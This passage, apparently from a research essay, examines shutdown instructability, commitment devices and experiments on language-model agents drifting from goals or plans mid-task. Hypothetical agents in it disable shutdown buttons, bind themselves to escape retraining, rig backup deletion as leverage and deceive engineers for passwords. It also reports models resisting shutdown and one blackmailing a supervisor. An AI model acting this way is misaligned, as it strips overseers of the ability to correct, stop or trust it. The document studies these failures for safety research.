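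This doesn't prevent a designer from proving that a particular agent is safe. It also doesn't apply to a fixed number of steps, which Nayebi shows overseers can check efficiently. After an attack, they could certify the agent for, say, the next thousand steps and then check it again, provided the agent still lets them inspect it.

### Shutdown instructability when the agent replaces its policy

The stricter condition that Carey and Everitt define in *Human Control*, shutdown instructability, concerns what an agent does and makes no assumption about its goal. A policy has this property if it meets three requirements:

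- It is *obedient*: if a person asks the agent to shut down, it does so with probability 1.
- It *ensures vigilance*: the person always asks for a shutdown when, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than shutting down.
- It is *cautious*: shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero for the person.

The third requirement stops an agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy that meets all three requirements has an expected value of at least zero. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a form of human control. Under this form of control, if the person's wishes changed without making them less vigilant, they would still do at least as well as by shutting the agent down.

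Utility indifference meets only a weaker version of their definition, and only under strong assumptions. *Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, can meet the full definition. A causally indifferent agent imagines one world in which people ask it to shut down and another in which they don't, and picks the policy with the best weighted score across the two. The weights are fixed, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the request, and the archive memo wouldn't change its choice. Unlike Hudson's agent, it prepares for a shutdown. But the proof assumes that the agent will keep the person vigilant. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm avoids that assumption by imposing the three requirements directly. To apply it, the designer needs to know the person's true values, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew those values could simply build an agent to pursue them.

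The property belongs to a particular policy, so it can lapse when the agent adopts another. Suppose an agent moving a company's records plans to stop halfway for an inspection. With that plan, continuing is worth 4 to the company and shutting down is worth 0, so a vigilant manager lets it continue. The agent then re-plans and drops the inspection, which makes continuing worth −6. A manager who could tell this from what they know but does nothing is no longer vigilant. If the agent hides the change, the manager may have no reason to intervene and can still count as vigilant, even though they no longer know enough to protect the company.

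Which requirement is at risk depends on when the agent re-plans. If it re-plans before the manager decides, it may also delete the old database, so that a shutdown would leave the company with nothing. If it re-plans after a shutdown request, the harm a shutdown would do is largely settled, but the agent may disobey.

One remedy is to treat the whole re-planning procedure as the policy. The rule "find the best plan given everything observed so far and take its first action" also gives an action for every history, so an engineer can ask whether this policy is instructable. The manager then needs to know both the agent's current plan and how it re-plans.

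Carey and Everitt also suggest, in a footnote, posing a separate shutdown problem at each time step and treating everything the agent has done so far as its first decision. Obedience and vigilance must hold with probability 1, so a policy that has them at each step has them at every history it can reach at that step. Caution is an average, so a policy can count as cautious even if people can use the button only at a heavy loss in some rare history. To guarantee caution at each step, the designer has to require it at each history separately.

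## Commitment devices and who controls them

An agent can lose every property in the last section by adopting a different policy. A designer can reduce that risk with a commitment device, which restricts what the agent can do later. In the mid-1950s, two economists explained why anyone might want fewer options. Thomas Schelling studied how having fewer options can help in bargaining. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire expects a harder fight and may withdraw. Strotz studied people who expect to abandon their own plans. They gain from locking money away even if nobody else knows they did it.

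The gym agent has Strotz's problem, because once it has bought the membership it would rather go home. The released agent has Schelling's problem, because its overseers release it only if they predict that it will stop for the inspection. A commitment device therefore helps this agent only if the overseers know about the device before they decide and the device still works after the release.

### Removing an option or charging for it

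After buying its membership, the gym agent values exercising at −1 and going home at 0. The gym could lock its doors until the session is over, or charge 2 for leaving early. Either would make the agent exercise and give a sophisticated agent a reason to buy the membership.

The charge and the locked door differ when something unexpected happens. Suppose the agent arrives with an injury, so that exercising costs 40 instead of 16 and is now worth −25. An agent that faces a charge pays 2 and leaves, but an agent behind a locked door has to exercise. If the agent is only tired, so that exercising costs 18 and is worth −3, it still prefers to pay the 2 and leave. Judged from the start, the full plan would still have been worth 0 that day, while buying, paying the charge and leaving is worth −2, so the charge was too small to keep the agent to the better plan.

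A designer can remove an option without knowing how much the agent might gain from it, but a designer who only penalizes the option has to prove that this gain can never exceed the penalty.

### Two field experiments

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a removal device with a rural bank on Mindanao in the Philippines. They randomly divided its clients into three groups. Marketers offered the first group an account that locked deposits until a date or savings goal the client chose. They visited the second group to encourage saving in ordinary accounts, and left the third alone. The locked account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one. Clients could withdraw early only for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area.

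Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account. After a year, average savings in the first group, including those who had declined, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the third, a difference equal to 81 per cent of what the clients had held before. The estimate is imprecise, and the average difference from the group that got only encouragement was not statistically significant. However, clients with the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely than that group to have increased their savings at all, a measure that a few large savers can't distort. Half of the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, since the lock prevented withdrawals but didn't require further deposits. Clients renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their date within the year.

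Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a financial penalty. The same bank offered smokers an account that they paid into for six months, usually through a collector who visited every week. They then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money, without interest, to those who passed and gave the rest to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11 per cent) signed. On average they put 553 pesos at risk, about what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

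Smokers knew the date of the six-month test, so they could pass it by abstaining for a few days. The researchers therefore rely more on a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake. Smokers who received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass it than the control group, depending on how the researchers treated people they couldn't test. The control group's pass rate was roughly 9 to 15 per cent, so the offer raised it by more than a third. Still, 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit and lost their deposits.

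Take-up of 11 or 28 per cent is an unreliable measure of how many people foresee their own lapses. Some of those who declined probably were naive, but others may have had no lapses to fear or wanted to keep their money within reach, and only 18 per cent of the smokers with the offer said they wanted to stop now. Some who accepted may have been hiding money from relatives. The characteristics of those who signed up are better evidence. Ashraf and colleagues had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos at once and a larger sum a month later, and then to make the same choice with both payments delayed by six months. Women who were impatient only in the immediate choice were more likely to open a locked account. The effect for men was similar but not significant.

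The smokers' failures suggest that foresight can also be partial. Someone may know they will be tempted and still choose too weak a device. *When Commitment Fails* describes another Philippine savings account, in which clients promised regular instalments and chose their own penalty for default. Average savings rose sharply, yet 55 per cent of those who opened the account defaulted and lost money. Giné and colleagues interpret their own result more favourably, suggesting that smokers knew they might fail and used the deposit to make one serious attempt. A designer shouldn't rely on an agent to volunteer for a device or to choose its strength.

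### How much choice to leave

Someone who expects only temptation should lock everything. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who also expects to learn something useful. This person will divide a fixed sum between spending c and saving k. Just before choosing, they learn how badly they need money now, a number θ that averages 1. In advance, they value the result at

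θ · U(c) + W(k)

but at the moment of choice they value it at

θ · U(c) + β · W(k)

where U and W are the values of spending and saving, and β is at most 1. The lower β is, the stronger the temptation. The two selves agree about θ, but only the later one observes it. If an outsider could verify θ, the person could sign a contract naming the right amount to save in each case. Otherwise, all they can do in advance is decide which divisions of the money will remain available.

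Suppose the sum is 100, U and W are logarithms, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.75. The table shows how much the person saves.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the earlier self wants | 67 | 50 | 40 |
| No restriction | 60 | 43 | 33 |
| Fixed amount | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum of 45 | 60 | 45 | 45 |

Without a restriction, the later self always saves too little, but it does respond to what it has learned. Fixing the amount at 50 removes the temptation but also stops the later self from using that information. In this example, the earlier self loses almost the same amount either way. The best rule is to require savings of at least 45 and let the later self choose any amount above that, which recovers about half of what the fixed amount loses compared with the ideal.

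Amador and colleagues prove that such a minimum is part of the best rule whenever θ has an upper limit. A later self with need θ chooses exactly as the earlier self would with need θ/β. Someone with a need of 1.2 therefore wants to save as if it were 1.6, but no need is above 1.5. Since nothing the person could have learned would justify that choice, they lose nothing by ruling it out. The best minimum goes somewhat further and binds everyone whose need is above a cutoff θ*, which satisfies

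θ*/β = average of θ among those above θ*

Here θ* is 0.9, and both sides equal 1.2. The minimum of 45 is what the earlier self would save for a need of 1.2. Stronger temptation raises this minimum, and if β were 0.5, the best rule would fix savings at 50 and leave no choice.

A minimum alone is the best rule only if high needs don't become rare too quickly as θ rises towards the cutoff. Otherwise, removing some middle options can help. For instance, if the need could only be 0.5 or 1.5 and β were 0.75, the person could leave themselves two plans, saving 67 or saving 40. The later self would pick the right one each time, because saving only 40 isn't tempting when the need is low. Ambrus and Egorov use the same model to show that charges for early withdrawal can also be part of the best contract, even though the earlier self regards any charge paid as money wasted.

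For an artificial agent, the designer takes the place of the earlier self. The 100 might be hours that the agent divides between doing a job and having people review it. θ is then what the agent learns about how much work the job needs. A minimum of 45 hours of review leaves the agent free to use that information, which a fixed timetable would ignore. The designer has to know roughly how the agent's priorities differ from their own and how large a legitimate need can get. Amador and colleagues show that full flexibility can be best if needs have no upper limit.

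Disabling a shutdown button is an easier case than dividing up hours. If nothing the agent could learn would justify disabling the button, the designer loses nothing by removing that option. Stopping for an inspection halfway through moving a database is a harder case, because the agent may have learned that pausing then would corrupt the records.

### A fixed policy

The most complete commitment device is to compute a policy before the episode and install it without a planner. Everything the designer proved about the policy then still holds during the episode, including for the gym agent and the released agent, whose best plans contain no violation. Anything the designer overlooked also stays in the policy, such as the archive agent's entry for the memo.

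The drawback appears in circumstances that the policy's author left out or got wrong. An agent whose policy copies files to a backup server every night will keep doing so after the server starts corrupting them, unless some entry covers corruption. The program doesn't compare continuations while it runs, so nothing prompts it to undo the arrangement. But one of its entries may start a second program that does plan, if that was the best action under the original goal.

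Freezing a language model's weights formally fixes its policy, but the model can still write a new plan in its output and then follow it, so the designer still has to certify how the model plans.

### Limits on when the agent may re-plan

A designer can let the agent plan only at set times or after listed events. Until it plans again, the agent carries out its latest plan, which people can examine before it takes effect. Planning less often also leaves fewer chances to renew a cap on risk.

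An agent that can re-plan only at checkpoints six hours apart will, on average, follow an outdated plan for three hours after an unexpected change. Letting it also re-plan in emergencies shortens the delay, but gives it a motive to cause an emergency or falsely report one. If its planner is off between checkpoints, the agent can't form that motive then, but it can plan a false report at the checkpoint before.

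The savings accounts partly solved this problem by requiring a client who claimed an emergency to show a hospital bill or a death certificate, which someone else had to issue. But a client who had promised to save a certain amount could borrow the shortfall for five minutes, unlock the account and repay the loan. Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that anyone did this. Similarly, an agent that may re-plan once it has processed 80 per cent of its files could mark unread files as processed, so the designer needs a measure of progress that the agent can't write to.

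### Permissions that someone else holds

The agent may be free to plan as it likes but lack the password for the shutdown server, or need an engineer's approval before it deletes anything. If the barrier holds, it gives a step-level guarantee for the actions it covers. Naive, resolute and sophisticated agents are all unable to take them, and the designer doesn't need to know what the agent wants.

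After the memo, the archive agent gains 57 by disabling the button, so it has a motive to get round the barrier and would give up as much as 57 to obtain the password. It might steal the password, or persuade an engineer that the server needs maintenance. For a capable agent, requiring permission is therefore more like adding a penalty to an action than removing the action. The penalty is whatever the agent must give up to deceive the permission holder or break in. Most of the Philippine savers also took a locked coin box to which only the bank had the key. The researchers describe the box as a largely psychological barrier because it was easy to break.

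If a person controls the commitment device, the agent has to wait for their answer when circumstances change, and they may refuse a sensible request because they don't know what the agent has learned. The person may also change their own plan. An engineer who intends never to waive an inspection may waive one the night before a deadline, much as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example plans not to build levees on a floodplain but builds them once people have moved in. An agent that foresees this can arrange its work so that inspections fall due just before deadlines. Requiring approval from a second person who has no deadline of their own would help.

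### Binding itself against correction

An agent that can bind itself may also use that power to protect its present goal from the people who want to change it. Suppose an agent values finishing its job at 10. There is an even chance that engineers will retrain it on Wednesday, after which it would do work worth only 2 by its present goal. If it does nothing, the expected value is 6. On Monday it can hand the job to a separate program that nobody can retrain, which reduces the value of the result by 1. The agent hands the job over because 9 is more than 6.

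On Wednesday the agent accepts retraining without protest, but the job still runs as the old goal required. The agent has done the same thing as a gym member who asks for the doors to be locked. Both acted on their earlier preferences to stop later ones from changing the outcome, and the device works the same way whether the later preferences come from temptation or from correction. A naive agent would do neither. Better foresight about its own later choices makes an agent more willing to accept useful restrictions, but also more likely to set up harmful ones.

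An agent can also use Schelling's kind of commitment against the engineers. For example, it could arrange for a company's backups to be deleted automatically if the agent ever stops sending a daily signal. Engineers who discover this have a strong reason to leave the agent running, and the agent never has to disobey an instruction. If the agent can't cancel the arrangement, the engineers can't remove the threat by persuading it to change its mind.

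Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore anything he said while the sirens sang. An agent that stays open to correction needs a different arrangement, in which people can both impose and lift its commitments and the agent can do neither. This makes its promises less convincing to outsiders. If an agent is committed to never paying a ransom but its operator can override that commitment, a blackmailer will put pressure on the operator. For most tasks, being able to correct mistakes is worth this loss of credibility.

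### A robot that commits before people act

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, study a robot that would have reason to bind itself for other people's benefit. Its objective is to preserve and increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. For each possible goal, the robot estimates a person's chance of attaining it, discounted for delay. In Heitzig and Potham's preferred version, it squares these estimates, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm, so someone who can bring about any one of four outcomes with certainty has 2 bits of power. The full objective combines these scores across people and over time, giving extra weight to the people with the least power.

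Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can bind itself at the start to any deterministic policy, and one perfectly rational person who regards as possible anything the robot hasn't ruled out. They prove that the robot can do no better than to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. Suppose the robot is going to unlock the east door of a building, but the person thinks the west door is more likely and would wait there. If the robot publicly commits to the east door, the person goes there and gets in.

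The proof compares the person's options with and without the commitment. The robot behaves identically in both cases, so the person could repeat their old plan and do just as well. With the commitment, they know what the robot will do and can choose the best response to it, which is at least as good as the old plan and usually better.

This commitment works in Schelling's way, by changing what someone else expects, and isn't meant to guard against later changes in the robot's preferences. Whether the robot would later prefer a different plan depends partly on a parameter for its aversion to uncertainty. The objective satisfies a Bellman equation only when that parameter is 1. For other values, the robot could later rank plans differently, and the commitment would then bind it to a plan it no longer preferred. The commitment would also prevent the robot from correcting its plan if its original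 model of the world was wrong.

People can't absorb a complete policy in advance, so Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with a few buttons. The robot labels each button with one policy, and the person commits the robot to that policy by pressing the button. The robot should choose labels that together cover the person's possible goals as well as they can. The person makes the decision, but only among the policies the robot has chosen to offer.

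Another proposition allows for human error. The robot promises to carry out one of two orders once the person has given it and confirmed it a set number of times, and to start again if a confirmation fails. With a 10 per cent error rate and a discount of 1 per cent per step, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two, so the robot asks for one confirmation. This commitment makes the robot predictable and still gives the person a chance to correct a mistake.

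The same objective can lead the robot to prevent its own destruction. In a model with a pause button and a button that destroys the robot, the robot usually keeps the pause button working, unless people are likely to use it often or depend heavily on the robot's help. But for most settings it disables the destroy button, because losing its help for good would permanently reduce people's power. Heitzig and Potham treat this result separately from the one about commitment, but nothing in the commitment result prevents the robot from binding itself to a policy that keeps the destroy button disabled. If it did, people who later concluded that it had misjudged their interests could not persuade it to change that policy.

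## What tests of language-model agents show about mid-task change

One could object that a language model with fixed weights never replaces its policy. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of an agent as a function that takes its instructions and interaction history and returns probabilities over its next action or thought. That function is a policy in the sense used so far. If the model reads a memo on Wednesday, reasons about it and drops Monday's plan, the same function is responding to a history that now includes the memo. On this view, a guarantee about the policy can't lapse mid-episode.

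The network is a single policy, as the objection says, but engineers rarely have a guarantee about the network. They usually prove something about an objective the model is supposed to have, or test the model in a limited number of situations. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences after 30 steps, so tests can cover almost none of them. The model's own reasoning also becomes part of its history, and may lead to histories that neither the proof nor the tests covered. Knowing that the network is a single policy doesn't tell an engineer what it does in those histories. Finding out requires checking whether a property the agent had at the start of a task still holds after something changes partway through.

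### A shutdown notice during a maths test

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-task change by announcing a shutdown. As Thorstad describes the experiment, thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model received a notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

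Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. The models still complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

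Thorstad warns against reading much into the original result. It comes from a single task with no serious harm at stake, one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after a plain instruction, and clearer instructions can remove that resistance. These are good reasons to doubt that the experiment predicts how agents would behave in a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's concern. They matter less to an engineer who wants to know whether good behaviour early in a task will last, because without the extra instructions, o3 and GPT-5 would have looked cooperative until the notice arrived.

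However, the experiment doesn't show that the notice changed any model's plan. The researchers recorded what the models did after the notice, but not what the models would have planned at the outset to do if they received one. A model's initial policy might already have been to keep working if someone tried to stop it, just as the archive agent's Monday policy already included sabotage.

Clearer instructions tell the model what to do after one kind of history, which works for events the designer foresees. But few designers would have thought to write an instruction for what happened in another experiment that Thorstad discusses. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

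### Goals that slip during long tasks

A shutdown notice is a single event, but an agent may also move away from its goal gradually, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. They told a model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal without telling it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget the model put into stocks that suited its assigned goal in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure. If the shares were 80 and 60 per cent, the score would be 0.2.

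Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximise profits. A more forceful instruction, to ignore emissions completely, reduced drift in all four. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do much better on this test. Models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. Each model then took over after 30 steps from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted. The instruction was still to maximise profits, but the earlier decisions on record went against that goal. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5-mini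 and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

A model that doesn't drift would never have produced that record itself, so the takeover started it from a history its own policy wouldn't reach. An evaluator would therefore learn little about how the model behaves from that point by watching it work from the beginning. Agents do end up with such histories, for instance when a company switches to a new model halfway through a project.

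Menon and colleagues also changed the goal itself. After the model had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they edited its standing instructions to minimising emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini 2.5 models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually did. Qwen and the standard Sonnet behaved rather like resolute agents, which is bad for safety because a person who edits an agent's goal mid-task is trying to correct it and wants it to drop the old plan.

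Of these drift studies, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following one property through a task. Its agents handled 12 coding requests, each involving the same choice between two options. The agents had a standing instruction to take one option, while comments in the code argued for the other. In one setting, the instruction was to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini followed it in every run at the first step and broke it in every run by the ninth. Counting only violations that the model had explicitly planned showed the same trend. The requests came in random order, so the later ones weren't systematically harder.

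Many engineers would welcome that violation, since it made the code more secure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely moved in the opposite direction, though Grok Code Fast 1 broke an instruction to protect privacy. But an engineer who checked only the first request would have certified that the agent followed an instruction it had abandoned by the ninth. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from re-planning, because the persuasive comments accumulated along with the agent's own work.

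Agents can also stop refusing partway through a task. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools over long tasks, found runs in which an agent first respected a safety limit and later broke it. This was uncommon in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones. The length of the text may affect refusals even when nobody pressures the agent. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to agents' tasks and found that some models refused more often as the text grew, while others refused less.

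### Plans that agents write and don't follow

Drift studies compare an agent's behaviour with a goal that someone else gave it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether agents keep to their own plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, they had three models write a plan and then work one action at a time with the plan in view. They counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out its steps in order, with any number of extra actions in between. On three of the four sets of tasks, agents kept their plans in 12 to 45 per cent of runs. They kept longer plans less often. In a simulated household, agents kept 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. These figures are rough, because two people who judged a sample of the runs agreed only weakly with each other and with the automatic check.

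This measure doesn't show why an agent left its plan. The agent may have learned something useful, lost track, or come to prefer another route. The plans also concerned how to do the task, and none contained a promise about safety. Even so, an engineer who approves an agent's written plan shouldn't assume the agent will follow it.

Oota and colleagues built the structure of the plan into the program that ran the model, so the agent could no longer depart from that structure. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48 per cent to 84 per cent with a plan divided into subgoals, and to 92 per cent when the program tried several plans and picked the best result. The program acts as a commitment device, which works whether or not the model tends to keep to plans.

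A milder remedy is to remind the agent of its plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs, most of them with a plan from their designers. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it and check the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped writing the test. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and led to more successful repairs. This suggests that some departures happen because the plan gets buried under later text. A reminder would be less likely to help if the agent remembers its plan but prefers a new one.

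That difference is easier to see in the games in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Five agents play ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately writes down what it intends to do, publicly announces an action, sees what the others have announced and then acts. The private plan shows whether an agent that broke its word had planned to. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick broke their announcements most often, more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the private plan. In those cases the agents were following their plans, as the archive agent was, and anyone reading the plans could have predicted the breaches.

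GPT-5.2 behaved differently in a game where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. It had planned only 4.5 per cent of its breaches there, and in 27.9 per cent of all cases it announced its intended action honestly and then did something else. It may have changed its mind on hearing that another player would volunteer. But each agent had also written down how it would react to the others, and the researchers' classification ignores those planned reactions and compares only the intended actions. Some apparent changes of mind may therefore have been part of the original plan. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan is itself model output and may not reflect what determines the model's choice.

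*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about written reasoning. The researchers made announcements on behalf of nine models, and the models broke them in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, usually without acknowledging this in their reasoning. This suggests that a monitor looking for an explicit decision to deviate would miss most deviations of this kind. The figure doesn't measure how well models keep their own plans, because the researchers assigned the announcements.

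### Patience and giving in

The gym agent dropped its plan because of how it discounted the future. Researchers usually test for this in language models by asking them to choose between sums of money on different dates. *Artificial Finance* (2025) used such answers from seven language models to estimate β, the measure of temptation from the savings model. The models tended to be more patient and less tempted by immediate rewards than people in most of the 53 comparison countries. Gemini's median β was 1.13, meaning it gave the future too much weight.

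An agent like that would also be inconsistent, but in the opposite direction from the gym agent. Suppose it otherwise discounts by 10 per cent a month and has to choose between $100 in one month and $105 in two. Today it prefers the $100, because the extra month's delay makes the $105 worth only $94.50 in comparison. A month later, the $100 is available at once and the $105 is worth 1.13 × 0.9 × $105, or about $107, so the agent decides to wait. Such an agent might plan to skip an inspection and then stop for it.

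Such estimates may not describe anything stable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a case in which Qwen3-4B, playing an assigned character, wrote that it would prefer $14 today, gave its reasons, and then chose to wait 19 days for $280. In another case, the model gave almost the same argument for taking $47 immediately whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it took the $47 over the $924 and waited for the $925.

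Questionnaires also don't show what a model does once it has started waiting. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Each simulated minute, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could take a reward of 1 and leave, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 after about 20 minutes. In 19,200 runs, 24.1 per cent of agents took the smaller reward. About half of those took it at the first opportunity, and the rest, roughly 11.6 per cent of all agents, waited at first and took it later.

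Hyperbolic discounting can't explain these later reversals. The larger reward gets closer every minute, so an agent that preferred to wait at the start should prefer waiting even more strongly later. One possible cause is chance, since models usually pick answers at random from a range of likely ones. For an agent that got past the first decision, an average chance of reversing of about 0.75 per cent a minute would be enough to produce the observed rate.

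The prompt also had a large effect. The odds of giving in during any minute were 66 times as high for agents told to act as children as for those told to act as adults. When Manakina and colleagues removed the ages and the instructions about craving sweets, almost every agent waited to the end. Requiring agents to question themselves before each decision, rather than just allowing it, raised the odds of giving in by 42 per cent. The study tested one small model on an artificial task, but this result fits Holton's suggestion that reopening a resolution can undo it.

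### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

The clearest comparisons of one safety property before and after a change come from agents that can edit their standing instructions, memory or tools while the model's weights stay fixed. Das and colleagues count an agent as having become misaligned if its safety score on the same range of tasks is lower after these updates than before. In one of their examples, feedback on an early task leads the agent to adopt a rule that is useful there. On a later task, the rule causes it to disclose access information that the recipient doesn't need. A paired agent that never updated itself keeps the information private.

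"SEABench" contains 48 sequences of such tasks, which the researchers ran with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Agents that updated themselves usually completed more of the later tasks than their paired agents, but also committed safety violations that their pairs didn't. The researchers revised the tasks to find such violations, so the results show that ordinary feedback can cause them, but not how often it does in normal use.

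*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports how an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B responded to the same test of harmful coding requests before and after it accumulated strategies from its own earlier work. The agent's refusal rate fell by 45 per cent, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the same before-and-after comparison for agents that browse the web or work in a simulated home.

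These studies show that an agent can lose a safety property through what it writes down, even when its network stays fixed. They don't isolate the effect of re-planning, because the agents change between tasks and no study records what they had planned to do in later tasks.

### How to test re-planning directly

None of these experiments takes a property such as leaving a shutdown button alone and compares what an agent plans to do after an event with what it does once the event has happened and it has re-planned. The DReST-trained language models and Hudson's prompted ones answered in a single turn, so tests of them couldn't make this comparison either.

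A suitable test could use a long task with a shutdown script that the agent can disable. Before the agent starts, the engineer copies it and asks the copy what to do if a shutdown notice arrives halfway. Asking the original would alert it. Since models don't always do what they say they will, the copy should give its answer as a rule that a separate program will carry out, so that the answer has consequences. The original agent then works to the halfway point, receives the notice and plans again.

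| The copy's rule | The agent after re-planning | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the script | Disables it | The violation was in the plan from the start |
| Leave it alone | Disables it | The guarantee didn't survive |
| Disable the script | Leaves it alone | Re-planning removed a violation |

The engineer would need further copies to find the cause. One could plan again at the halfway point without a notice, to test whether the length of the task or the act of planning is enough to change its behaviour. Another could receive the notice but continue without being told to plan again. The last could read the whole history up to the notice before starting work, and then write a rule for that point. If it chose to disable the script when the first copy hadn't, the first copy had probably overlooked something that the full history revealed. If it still chose to leave the script alone,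 the cause would more likely be the agent's goal or its way of ranking options. An engineer can run these tests because a program can be saved at any point and run again from there, whereas economists have to infer such things from their subjects' choices and bids.

The engineer would also have to repeat the test many times, because models answer partly at random. If 300 runs all passed, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, and that risk would add up in an agent that re-plans often.
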